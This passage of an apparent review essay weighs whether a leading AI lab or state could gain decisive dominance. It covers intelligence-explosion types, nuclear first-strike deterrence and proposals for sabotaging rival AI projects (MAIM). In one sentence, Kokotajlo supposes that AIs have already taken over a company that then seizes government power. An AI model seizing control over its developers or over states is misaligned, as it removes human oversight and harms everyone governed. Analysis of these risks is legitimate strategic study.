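The two men also had different organisations in mind. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead in technology and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this could happen faster as progress speeds up. He doubted that a company could, because a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would account for a large share of the world's spending, and so would look more like a coalition of states than a business.

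In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which would raise its output to $10 trillion. Laboratories are much bigger now. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing this year, and reaching the same output from there would take a 200-fold increase. The target may also be too high, as one commenter argued, because a project could dominate just by defeating the world's armies or stealing what others produce. Christiano thought it more likely that a government would seize the assets of a rich company.

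Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, all made more effective by its AI. He added that he usually imagined AIs had already taken over the company.

The East India Company's history supports both men. In 1757 the company promised the throne of Bengal to the ruler's general, then defeated the ruler with about 3,000 soldiers. Eight years later it was collecting taxes from more people than lived in Britain. But in 1858 the British government took over its territories. An AI laboratory is easier to control than a trading company months away by sea, because the laboratory's data centres, staff and electricity supply are on some government's territory. Bostrom expected governments that saw an intelligence explosion coming to monitor the leading projects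 or take them over. He worried that they might miss a small secret project, but one that needs 100,000 chips is hard to hide.

### From a better model to power over others

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest claim about the leader's advantage. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that those who have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will have "complete dominance" over those who don't. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers.

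In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, thinks many of the benefits of advanced AI will take years to become tangible, because someone has to validate each discovery and manufacture each product. He also expects AI to advance unevenly, so that no country is ahead in everything at once. Armies also have to learn to use new technology. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many of them were better armed, but Germany used its tanks far more effectively. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) suggest that the American military might need to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI.

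How much the leader depends on factories and other countries varies with the source of its progress. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish intelligence explosions by how much of AI development feeds back on itself. They call their probability estimates, which ignore obstacles such as regulation and war, very rough.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would hold power |
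|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI software | Training a new model, months | About 50% | Owners of the best algorithms and most chips, perhaps a single American company |
| AI-technology | Software and chip designs | Producing enough new chips, many months | About 75% | Also chip-industry companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | Software, chip designs and chip production | Building chip factories, years | About 90% | Also mining, construction and energy companies, with larger roles for China and the Gulf states |

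A software explosion therefore offers one laboratory its best chance of a large lead, because the laboratory needs nothing new from outside suppliers. But better software does not build anything physical. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. A laboratory six months ahead of a rival with equal chips would have only those six months to do something irreversible, and a chip factory takes years to build.

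In another of their scenarios, software improves at least a millionfold over a few months, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to build chips and factories. The leader might then also gain an industrial lead before others caught up.

Rivals could also form a coalition. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult. He believed that AI research depended on rare, talented people working face to face, and that a coalition large enough to matter would leak. Other countries could more simply restrict the supply of chips. The Netherlands makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Together they could deny a leader new chips without matching its research, but the leader would keep the ones it already had.

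Nuclear weapons may be the hardest obstacle to dominance. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, two guests said that AI could not help an attacker reach command bunkers 700 metres underground, though it might help disrupt the networks that connect leaders to their weapons. They did not think even a 95 percent effective first strike would change the basic stakes. Russia has about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads, so such a strike would leave it with about 85.

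*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the attacker's choice as an equation. Let π be the probability that a first strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of attacking. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π.

If I is small and π is 50 percent, the prize must be worth more than D to justify a first strike. If π rises to 95 percent, the prize only has to be worth more than a nineteenth of D. So AI that made first strikes more reliable would weaken deterrence long before it made them safe.

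The same model gives a bleaker result for a race to build AGI. A country that waits does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, because its rival may go ahead anyway, and a country cannot retaliate against a rival for building AI the way it could for a missile attack. The size of the possible disaster therefore does not affect the decision to deploy.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes sabotage as a substitute for retaliation. It predicts that states would sabotage any rival project that threatened to give one country control of superintelligence, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as attacks on data centres. If every country expected this, none would try for a monopoly. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

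*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. The Iranian case suggests that sabotage delays a programme without ending it. A computer worm probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later enriched more uranium than before.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM on the grounds that AI projects are easy targets. Large data centres give off too much heat to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Mazarr disagrees, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Once training is finished, an attack would have to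 destroy every place that had the parameters, because a few dozen chips can run a copy of the model.

The attacker also needs to know when to act, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that rivals may not see enough of each other's progress to tell. Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections and say that fully automated AI research should provoke a response. They expect such automation to take months or years to produce superintelligence, whereas their critic David Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks. MAIM would therefore work best in a slow takeoff, when the leader has less chance of dominating anyway.

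In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone, because a country that stops its programme to avoid an attack loses about as much as the attack would take from it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a determined country to spend money on defences, which would slow it down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if those defences made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missiles would remain.

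A rival might start a war because it believes the leader will soon dominate, even if that belief is wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries, who may hold back if they believe a more powerful America would not use its power against them. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and also recommends spending more to protect infrastructure and computer networks.

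Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, because a country confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less reason to race or strike first. A later RAND analysis suggests that a company or country that lost the race to advanced AI might still pull ahead if it coped better with the accidents and disruption that followed.
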